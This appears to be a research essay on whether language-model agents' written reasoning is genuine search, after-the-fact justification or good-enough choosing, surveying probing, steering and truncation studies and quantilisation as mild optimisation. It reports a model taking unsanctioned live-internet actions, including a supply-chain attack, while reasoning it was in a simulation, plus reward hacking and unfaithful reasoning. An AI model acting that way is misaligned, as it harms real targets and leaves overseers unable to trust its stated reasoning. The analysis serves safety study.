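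Some designs replace written text with internal computation. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word, so opaque depth grows with every step. Raschka quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, even these models would need written text for a very long search.

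### Why training on outcomes should favour searching

A model that can search in text won't necessarily do so. The main reason to expect it to is reinforcement learning. If developers reward only correct final answers, any habit of reasoning that leads to more correct answers should become more common.

Suppose a model's first idea solves half of all problems, and in 90% of its chains the model gives that answer without checking it. In the other 10% it runs a check that catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. After a failed check, the model tries a second idea, which is also right half the time. These chains succeed in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 70% of cases. If the developers keep only the successful chains and train the model to write more like them, the share of chains with a check rises from 10% to 13.5%. After ten such rounds, with the same success rates, it is about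 76%. Backtracking can therefore become common without anyone teaching it, as long as the model sometimes backtracks at the start. That is likely if the model learned from human writing, because people write things like "wait, that can't be right".

This works best if the problems keep changing, because a model that sees the same problem repeatedly can memorise the answer. Wentworth argues in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that sufficiently varied training should produce a general ability to search for plans. In a comment on that essay, Thane Ruthenis added that an agent that often faces situations it could not have memorised a response to is under direct pressure to become a general problem-solver.

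The pressure disappears if the model can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones. In the example, if the model's check caught no errors, the longer chains would succeed only half the time, like the shorter ones. Penalising length also weakens the pressure. Developers mostly reward answers that a computer can check, so a purchasing agent's habit of searching would probably have to carry over from training on mathematics and programming.

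### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay by the researcher Beren, distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimisation works out the best answer to each problem as it comes up. Amortised optimisation trains a function on many problems and their solutions, and the function then maps new problems directly to answers. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little. The method is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread over all the later answers, so the average per answer falls with use.

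A chess program that explores thousands of continuations before each move is a direct optimiser, while a network that takes in a board position and outputs a move is an amortised one. With unlimited computing time, the search program would find the best move, but the network could only get as good as its training data allow. The chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues describe combine the two methods.

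On this account, a chain of passes through a language model need not be amortised, even though each single pass is. A child doing long division recalls every step from the times tables but still computes a quotient they have never seen. Likewise, each line of the hospital chain could be a learned reaction that takes little compute, while the chain as a whole compares the options at this week's prices. Beren's essay describes chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a "very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

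But a whole chain of reasoning can also be amortised. A model trained on many texts in which a buyer considers the cheap supplier, worries about punctuality and chooses the dependable one could reproduce the entire story, including the hesitation. One way to test for this is to change the facts. If A's delivery rate drops to 70%, A is both more expensive and less punctual than B. A model that is comparing the two will now prefer B, while one that is repeating the story will still order from A.

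Ling and colleagues argue that reasoning models tend to commit to a line of thought without first assessing which is most promising. To address this, their program pauses the model at each paragraph break, scores several possible opening words and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If they are right, an ordinary chain of thought is poorly guided, but it is still a search provided that the model abandons lines of thought that fail.

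### A search without an objective

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires an explicitly represented objective, but the invented chain contains no score. It includes objections to B's lateness and A's price, but no monetary value for avoiding a late delivery. If an on-time delivery is worth 100, the chain's conclusion is wrong. Perhaps the model applies whatever standard comes up at each step.

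One reply is that the prompt contains the objective. Wentworth describes general-purpose search as a process that takes almost any problem or goal as input and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An agent instructed to keep the theatres supplied at a reasonable price has its goal in its input and can consult it at every step. But "reasonable" doesn't specify how to make the trade-off that decided between A and B, and the model may make it differently from one chain to the next.

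A better reply is to give up the claim that the agent maximises. The definition of search that Nwadike and colleagues use requires only a test for when to stop. Someone looking for a way out of a maze is searching, even if they don't rank the exits. On this reply, written reasoning can be a search without being explicit optimisation.

### Looking ahead as prediction

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a model can plan ahead only to work out what is likely, without any preference about what happens. Demski accepts that a trained network may contain a learned process of induction, but hesitates to call that process an optimiser.

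Evidence that a model looks ahead is not enough to show that it has a goal. Suppose a model is choosing between "a" and "an", and gives "accountant" an 80% probability of coming next and "bookkeeper" 20%. A pure predictor then gives "an" a probability of 80% and "a" 20%. It has looked ahead without trying to bring about either word. Similarly, a model could write out a comparison of suppliers because a careful buyer would probably write one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also notes that training on next-token prediction doesn't stop a model from considering the future.

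A defender of the search view can accept this for a model trained only to predict. If the model correctly predicts each line of a careful buyer's comparison, and the order placed depends on those lines, the comparison has taken place. Demski's argument is a stronger objection to attributing preferences to the model than to calling its text a search. Demski also grants that good prediction involves some agency in principle, especially when time is limited. A predictor that can't compute everything has to choose what to compute next.

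Reinforcement learning complicates the purely predictive account. If developers reward sentences that contain "accountant", the probability of "an" rises from 80% towards 100% and no longer matches how often people write the word there. The model's text now tends towards an outcome, though this may be no more than a habit that the rewards have changed.

### The cost of searching

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training favours search because a procedure for finding good answers can be stored more compactly than the answers themselves. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, objects that training adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and number of steps are already fixed, rather than looking for the shortest program. The shortest sorting program, for example, probably shuffles the items at random until they happen to be in order, which is far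 too slow to be useful. Because a network has limited computation, any used to evaluate bad candidates is unavailable for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore thinks that training may well produce a bundle of heuristics, except in settings such as random mazes, which have few regularities to exploit.

Wentworth replied that efficient search starts with the tightest constraint instead of going through complete plans one by one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that their calendar is tight but that there are shops everywhere, so they pick a free time first, then the shop nearest to where they will be. Choosing the time first rules out most plans before they have considered any in detail, and leaves a smaller problem they can solve in the same way. Vendrov found this largely persuasive and came to think inner search more likely. But Vendrov thought that solving subproblems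 with the same procedure would favour search only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and standard transformers aren't recurrent.

A transformer that writes out its reasoning feeds its results back in as input, and Merrill and Sabharwal describe the written tokens as a kind of recurrent state. The amount of computation isn't fixed either, since the model can write more when a problem is hard. Vendrov's objection is therefore much stronger against search inside a single pass than against search in text. It still applies somewhat to search in text, because writing takes time and money. For a routine order, recalling the usual supplier takes less of both than searching, so efficient training should produce an agent that searches mainly when the order is unusual.

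Vendrov and Wentworth also mean different things by "search". For Vendrov, a process is more like search the more candidates it evaluates, and a person who considers a few dozen possibilities isn't doing much searching. By that standard, a chain that considers two suppliers hardly counts as search. Wentworth cares more about whether the same procedure works for a wide range of goals. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody has a clear idea of what the term covers, and that search algorithms are more varied than the usual examples suggest. Counting the candidates in real chains would help to show whether they are searches in Vendrov's sense. A test for Wentworth's sense would be to give the purchasing agent an unfamiliar goal, such as buying from the supplier with the shortest delivery route, and see whether it can find a good plan for that too.

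## The view that the choice comes first and the words justify it

The number of candidates in a chain of thought does not show that comparing them decided the choice. The hospital's purchasing agent could settle on supplier A while reading the order request, then write a balanced discussion of both suppliers that was bound to end with A. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this "post-hoc reasoning" and refer to the answer the model already has as its "pre-committed answer".

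If this view is right, neither the agent's questions about its role nor its objections to B explain why it ordered A. Rewriting the questions would change the agent's written reasoning, but it would still order the same gloves. The view leaves open how the network settled on A. It could have been through habit or through a comparison short enough to fit in a single pass, so the agent might still be optimising in a way that its written reasoning doesn't show.

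### Roots in human psychology

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the real causes of their behaviour, so they explain it with a plausible theory of why anyone would act that way.

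Jonathan Haidt similarly argued in 2001 that moral verdicts usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then use reasoning to defend those verdicts. People who condemn a harmless taboo act often keep their verdict after someone has rebutted every reason they gave. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to judge their arguments.

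These findings and theories are about people and apply to language models only by analogy. A shopper explains a choice after making it, whereas a model writes its reasons before it acts. But the model may still have decided before it wrote them. Cox and colleagues also give a reason to expect such post-hoc reasoning in models. A model that is already confident gains little by working out the answer again, and if it makes a mistake in its reasoning, it may do better to return to its original answer than to continue from the mistake.

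### Reasons that leave out a cause

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. Cox and colleagues describe two earlier lines of work that found unfaithful chains. Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and found that when reasoning models used a hint, their reasoning disclosed this less than 20% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and found systematic biases in the yes-or-no answers, which the models then justified in their reasoning.

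Reasoning text can influence a choice even if it leaves out one of the causes. Suppose the purchasing agent leans towards A because A comes first in its list, but never writes this down. Despite that leaning, it might have ordered from B if it hadn't written its paragraph about cancelled operations. To find out whether the text affects the choice, researchers have to look for the decision inside the network, or change something and see whether the action changes too.

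### Reading a decision before the text

Researchers look for a decision inside the network by recording its activations (internal activity) at one point in many runs and training a probe to predict the eventual action from them. They usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random case of one action higher than a random case of the other.

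Suppose a probe scores five of the hospital's orders. The three that go to A get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the two that go to B get 0.6 and 0.2. The A order has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an A order and a B order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful when one action is rare. If an agent stays silent 87% of the time, a probe that always predicts silence is 87% accurate, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

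Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether a request called for an outside tool such as a weather service. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The decision read by the probe at this point matched the one it read at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. The early signal is therefore strong, although the reading could still change in a sizeable minority of cases.

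Cox and colleagues found something similar in five older models without reasoning training, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The AUROC before the chain was mostly above 0.90 on questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. The chain also generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65% to 90%. It made almost no difference to that model's accuracy on anachronisms.

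### Pushing the decision

A readable decision could still be a by-product that has no effect on the action. Steering tests this by changing the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, did the same for cases where it didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction v. While the model ran, they replaced its activation h with

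h + αv

where α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes away from calling a tool. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with 100 cases in each cell. The paper's abstract puts the overall range at 7% to 79%.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a tool call | Pushed away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
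| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but then treated the volume tool as if it could play the song, and set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models to classify such changes. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two models agreed on 58 of the flips towards a tool call, and classified 53 of these as cases where Qwen3-4B had invented facts or wishes to support the call.

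This shows that a model can produce fluent reasons for a choice that someone else imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that the choice normally comes before the text, because the steering continued while the model wrote. The steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the action. That explanation fits the finding that Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly (62% against 29% for steering towards a tool call on When2Call). If the text only justified a choice already made, it is hard to see why writing it would make the choice easier to change.

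Cox and colleagues steered their models in the same way and got two kinds of bad reasoning. Sometimes the model made up a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. The second kind suggests that steering can change the answer without acting through the written argument, though Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have made a particular final answer word more likely. They had little success steering one reasoning model.

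### A decision that appears late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and has to choose whether to speak up or stay silent. The prompt contains no obvious right answer. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without written reasoning.

| Point at which the probe read the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 0.664 |
| A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
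| End of reasoning | 0.976 |

A simple classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. So for three-quarters of the chain, the probe found hardly anything about the decision that couldn't be predicted from the wording of the prompt. When Mendi and Bent trained a version of the model to decide directly, without reasoning, a probe could read its decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The same network can therefore decide immediately or leave the decision open, depending on how it was trained and run.

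They also trained a probe to identify which of five kinds of situation the model faced, such as a factual error that needed correcting or a term that needed defining. The probe was right about half the time before the reasoning and about a third of the time at the end. This roughly matches the order of March and Olsen's questions, which start with the situation and end with the action. But the kind of situation is a property of the conversation, so the probe's early accuracy may show only that the model had understood what it read.

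The late result also has limits. It comes from 196 short, reconstructed conversations, and Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal in full conversations.

### A word about to appear

A successful probe may be detecting the words the model is about to write rather than a decision. When the purchasing agent is about to write "B charges only 40", its activations must contain the information needed to produce the letter B, even if it later orders from A. A probe at that point could predict B with high confidence.

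Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether the choice comes first by training two probes at the same place in the text, one for the next candidate the model would name and one for its final answer. They chose places in logic puzzles where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet named the right one. The first probe was correct 97% of the time and the second 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to read only when the model was about to write it. The probe for the final answer was at chance sixteen words or word-parts before the model wrote it, and right 86% of the time one word or word-part before.

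An exploratory test also replaced the activity just before one candidate's name with activity from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed. The probe had found a real signal that affected the output, but that signal controlled the next name rather than the final answer.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, and the probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had mentioned any option, which an upcoming word can't explain.

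### Why these results need not conflict

The prompt makes some of these decisions easier than others. A model can tell from the list of tools whether any of them can play a song, which is most of what it needs to decide. It is less clear whether a remark would help a conversation or interrupt it, so the model may have to work through what has been said.

A high AUROC also doesn't mean that each decision is fixed. Suppose half the hospital's orders are for operating theatres and the rest are for offices. The agent chooses A in 90% of theatre orders and 10% of office orders. A probe that detects only the type of order then has an AUROC of 0.90, because it usually ranks the A orders above the B orders. In one order out of ten, the agent makes the less common choice for that type of order, and something in the reasoning may cause this. The early signal could therefore reflect a strong leaning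 that the agent usually follows but sometimes reverses as it reasons.

The problem of the upcoming word affects the studies differently. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their earliest readings before the reasoning began, when the next words were unlikely to name the action. Mendi and Bent took their last reading at the end of the reasoning, right before the model wrote its decision. Their score of 0.976 could therefore reflect either a decision that had just formed or an older one that the probe had only just become able to detect. The low scores before it don't prove that there was no decision, since a probe can miss information stored in another form.

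### Cutting and editing the chain

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They kept only chains that had helped, leaving out questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped within a single sentence, on average near the middle of the chain. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

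They then altered a fifth of the numbers on one side of the jump in gpt-oss-20b's answers to competition mathematics. The final answer stayed the same 61% of the time when the altered numbers came before the jump, and 95% of the time when they came after it. The later text often contained hedging and rechecking that had almost no effect on the answer. In these cases the model wrote some text, then made its choice, then wrote more text that only looked like deliberation.

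Much larger models also show a difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly needed recall, a probe could read the final answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable gradually as the reasoning went on. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in answers where the probe also showed a large change of belief, so they are not always for show.

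In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put a mistake into one step of a correct chain of reasoning, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | General knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
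| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

When numbers in a hard arithmetic task were altered, Gemma's share rose to 64.5%. Human annotators thought the automatic labels overstated its errors on hard reasoning, but their own labels gave the same ranking of the three models. DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three with reasoning training, was much less likely to follow a planted mistake on the harder tasks.

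A model that ignores a planted mistake may not have decided in advance, because the original question is still in its input and it can redo the step correctly. If it writes out the correction, with a remark such as "wait, the problem says 3", the text helps it reach the answer even though the answer stays the same. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) looks for steps with minimal effect on the answer, which it calls decorative, by altering numbers both in the step and in everything before it. Altering the earlier text matters because a step can look useless only because another one contains the same information.

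Cutting removes information as well as reasoning, as *CRoS* (2026) points out. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly found that cutting late steps removes padding if the model has already reached its answer, and real computation if it hasn't. Mendi and Bent partly addressed this problem by comparing a cut with filler. When they cut the reasoning in half, 28% of the decisions to speak or stay silent changed, compared with 40% when they replaced it with neutral text of the same length. Most of the effect of a cut could therefore come from disturbing the format, but the first half of the real reasoning kept some decisions in place. It did so before any probe could read the decision, which suggests that it supplied material for a choice the model had yet to make.

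Cox and colleagues found that models can also abandon an early answer. When they replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a misleading chain on the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The models followed bad reasoning even though they hadn't needed any reasoning to answer. A note from a tool or another agent can therefore overturn an agent's choice, even if the agent's own text would only have justified that choice.

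### Judging an act and carrying it out

A model's opinion of an act may not predict whether the model will carry it out. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In October AISI published a post on why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches its victims through software they rely on.

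Suppose a model made such an attack but, when asked separately, called it harmful. Anyone who thinks the choice comes first could say that the model's moral judgement never influenced the act, but there would be other explanations. The model gave its judgement in answer to a question about harm, and acted in the middle of a task about breaking into a system. Leibo and colleagues would expect such different contexts to lead to different continuations. A searching agent might also have recognised the harm but given more weight to finishing the task. Whichever explanation was right, the judgement alone would not have predicted the act.

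Anthropic describes "biased reasoning" in its account of separate incidents, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Haidt's lawyer reasons in a similar way, starting from the verdict and explaining away whatever doesn't fit. But if Claude went ahead because it had written that the target was only a simulation, the biased text was part of the cause. Editing the sentence about the simulation and rerunning the agent would help to show whether the sentence contributed to the decision or only justified it.

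### Which decisions depend on the text

The text a model writes before choosing seems to matter least when the prompt nearly settles the choice, or when the model can recall the answer. For the hospital agent, that probably includes deciding whether to look up the stock level and placing a routine order with the usual supplier. The text matters most when the agent needs intermediate results that it can't work out in one pass, as when it must determine whether gloves from a certain factory can reach the hospital through a chain of wholesalers. For judgement calls, such as whether to interrupt a conversation, the text seems to have a modest but measurable effect.

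The boundary depends on the model as well as the task. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models that Boppana and colleagues compared, the largest had a readable answer much earlier than the smallest on the same questions. As models improve, more decisions will probably be settled before the writing starts, and an overseer will learn less from the text about how the agent made them. For the choice between A and B, the most direct test would be to change the line about B's late deliveries in the agent's reasoning, without changing the prompt, and count how often the order changes over many runs.

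## The view that verbal deliberation is good-enough choosing

Even if the written reasoning determines where the order goes, the hospital's purchasing agent may not be using it to find the best supplier. The agent could go through suppliers one at a time and order from the first that would keep the theatres running at an acceptable price. If A meets that standard, the agent never learns that a third supplier, C, is just as punctual and charges 50.

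Herbert Simon called good-enough choosing "satisficing". In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he questioned the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has ample knowledge, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to work out which action ranks highest. He proposed instead a chooser who sets an aspiration level, or standard for what is good enough, and accepts an option that meets it. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) quotes a passage in which a chess player needs only to look for a "good" move instead of the "best" one.

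*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this to AI agents, arguing that they satisfice because their limited information, computation and time prevent them from optimising over all possible futures. But these limits alone don't imply satisficing. A chess program can't examine every line of play either, yet it picks the highest-scoring move among those it has examined. A satisficer would instead stop once an option met its standard.

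Ordinary language suits good-enough choosing. For example, an instruction to keep the theatres supplied "at a reasonable price" sets a standard to meet, without specifying a quantity to maximise. The view is also compatible with calling the text a search in Nwadike and colleagues' sense.

A satisficer is easy to confuse with a maximiser that accounts for the cost of searching. Suppose each new quote is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and getting one costs 2. If the best quote so far is worth t, another quote will improve on it by an average of (100 − t)²/200. This equals the cost of 2 when t = 80, so a maximiser stops at the first quote above 80, exactly like a satisficer with a pass mark of 80. If the cost of a quote falls to 0.5, the maximiser holds out for 90, while the satisficer has no reason to change its pass mark. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*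 (2026) treats satisficing as more than a low-effort approximation to optimising. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes, as when a foraging animal needs only enough energy to survive the night.

### The trouble with the highest score

If agents that reason in words do satisfice, many AI safety researchers would see that as an advantage. They have long looked for forms of mild optimisation, meaning selection deliberately weaker than taking the highest-scoring option, because a score is usually a measurable proxy for what people really want. Selecting hard for a high score tends to find the options for which the proxy is wrong.

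Suppose the hospital's software gives each purchasing plan a score equal to the share of possible plans it beats, so that scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 95% of plans, the score is also the plan's true worth. The top 5% got there through errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a price, and are worth nothing. The software now uses best-of-n, keeping the top scorer among n plans that the model drafts. The chance that all n scores fall below x is xⁿ, and from this the average true worth of the chosen plan works out as

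n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

| Plans drafted | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

As the number of plans grows, the chosen plan's score keeps rising, but its true worth peaks at four plans and then collapses. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this peak the hacking threshold. They compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated most. Their main theorem shows that, for best-of-n and several related methods, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. With a bad enough proxy, any selection at all lowers the true reward.

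In this example, a satisficer that drafts plans until one scores at least 0.5 gets an average worth of 0.65, more than best-of-n achieves for any n. The average falls to 0.46 with a pass mark of 0.9, and to zero with 0.95, because every plan that passes is then an error. Good-enough choosing protects the hospital only if the pass mark is well below the range where the score fails.

Good-enough choosing also reduces performance. If the score were right about every plan, best-of-50 would achieve a worth of 0.98, while the satisficer with a pass mark of 0.5 would achieve only 0.75. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) grants the intuition that finding a way to cheat a score takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. But it expects a general limit on optimisation to reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because the limit would restrict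 an agent's planning everywhere.

### How far selection can raise a risk

Mild selection is also attractive because one can calculate how much harm it could add even if one doesn't know which acts are harmful. The calculation starts from the base distribution, which is the model's probability of producing each possible act before any selection.

Let H be some harmful act, such as inventing a delivery record. If the agent drafts acts until one passes its test, the chance that it ends up with H is

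P(H given pass) = P(H and pass) / P(pass) ≤ P(H) / P(pass)

The inequality holds because "H and pass" can't be more probable than H alone. When half of all drafts pass, the risk at most doubles, even if every harmful draft passes.

A quantiliser makes the limit explicit. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser sorts the acts in the base distribution by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q. No act can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For best-of-n the limit is n, since H can win only if at least one of the n drafts is H, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np. The table starts from a harmful act with a base probability of 1 in 10,000.

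| Method | Largest factor | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draft until one passes, when half pass | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | Just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Maximiser over all possible acts | No limit | Certainty |

If a satisficer and a quantiliser use the same score, and a fraction q of drafts passes, they do the same thing. They behave differently when circumstances change. If suppliers raise their prices and only one plan in 1,000 still meets the old pass mark, the quantiliser's factor stays at 10, but the satisficer's rises to 1,000, which puts the limit on the probability of the harmful act at 1 in 10. A satisficer with a very demanding standard is barely milder than a maximiser. A comment on the essay *When to use quantilization* describes the same problem among teachers paid by their pupils' test scores. With a cut-off instead of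 a sliding scale, good teachers can pass without teaching to the test, but bad teachers still have a strong incentive to do it.

The quantiliser also does better than best-of-n at the same factor. With a factor of 10, its choices beat 95% of the alternatives on average, against 91% for best-of-10. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that quantilising is optimal among strategies that keep harm within such a limit.

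All these limits apply to a single choice. If an agent makes ten choices and each can make an action up to twice as likely, a particular sequence of ten actions could become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. This matters when the harm comes from the combination of actions, as when a buyer splits one large order into ten small ones to stay below the amount that needs a manager's approval. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

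### The acts the model starts from

Limiting an increase in risk to tenfold helps little if the risk is already large, so the safety of quantilising depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected any apple, whereas optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad ones to choose from. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a trustworthy heap would come from.

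A language model is an obvious candidate, because it has learned from what people write. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model as a natural way to build a quantiliser. The prompt can supply the condition, for instance by asking for the plan of a buyer who has won awards for saving money. But conditioning on a prompt is a kind of selection. The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey points out that the relevant q is then the probability that a person would have written that prompt, which is tiny. If one human text in a million began like the agent's prompt, the factor would be a million, which would make the guarantee worthless.

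Training on outcomes changes how likely the model is to generate each candidate. If rewards have raised the probability of an invented delivery record from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, best-of-10 could select one in nearly a tenth of cases. Selection still multiplies the probability by up to ten, but the initial probability is now a hundred times higher.

*When to use quantilization* adds a condition about hidden effects, the consequences that the score leaves out. The guarantee is useful if hidden effects can only make an act worse than its score. If an act could also have enormous hidden benefits, the base distribution might be acceptable only because its benefits offset its losses, and selecting by score could keep the losses while discarding the benefits. In that case, only plain imitation of the base distribution gives any guarantee.

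A mild chooser might also hand the job to a stronger optimiser. *Soft optimizer* warns that a satisficer may approve of building a maximiser, since a maximiser's plans are usually good enough. The purchasing agent could do this with one line of code that scores 10,000 plans and returns the cheapest. MIRI answers that a quantiliser avoids such delegation if delegation is rare in its base distribution. However, human buyers routinely run optimisation software, so a model that imitates them probably would too.

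### Pass marks and softer selection in practice

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade and Ghosal, 2025) presents SITAlign, a text-generation method that maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring other scores only to reach a threshold. For each next token, it takes several likely candidates and estimates the final scores of an answer that continues with each one. It then raises the probability of the better candidates, giving more weight to any secondary score at risk of missing its threshold.

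The case for a threshold rests on a small experiment in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, and a second model scored their harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising scores above −12 would gain little. With a harmlessness threshold, the paper's method, SITAlign, beat the best earlier method by 22.3% in how often GPT-4 rated its answers at least as helpful as the alternative.

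SITAlign is a hybrid that satisfices on harmlessness and maximises helpfulness. Its formal constraint applies to the average harmlessness score over possible continuations, so some very harmless continuations can offset a harmful one. The 90% figure comes from ordinary answers, and the harmless share could be lower among answers that are picked for helpfulness and only just reach the threshold.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in simulated robots. A robot model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and an imperfect simulator scored them for safety and progress. One selection rule discarded every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then took the remaining one with the most progress. This rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it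 had 75. A filter can't remove errors it shares with the score, and a larger set of candidates makes it more likely that one with such an error will be selected.

On average across all 60 tasks and three types of simulator error, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. The harm was limited to the hardest human-safety tasks with one type of error, where safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

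Khalaf and colleagues recommend soft best-of-n as a hedge. It picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the λ at the hacking threshold, but it needs a sample of cases where the true reward is known. In the robot study, soft selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% with one type of simulator error and from 44.5% to 45.8% with another. Khattar and colleagues call this a modest mitigation.

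Another approach is to keep choosing the highest-scoring answer but penalise unusual ones. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict how the scoring model internally represents typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably atypical, and the method lowers its score. On school mathematics, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates, while the cautious version still got 81.1%. On hard reasoning tasks, the ordinary method fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The cautious version stays close to what the model typically writes, which is also what makes a quantiliser safe.

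*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) shows that the right degree of mildness depends on how the scores are distributed. When very few candidates score near the top, taking the highest is fairly safe, and a cautious selector would pass over good candidates. When many score near the top, the selector should be more cautious, because extreme scores are the most likely to be inflated.

### How a chain of thought ends

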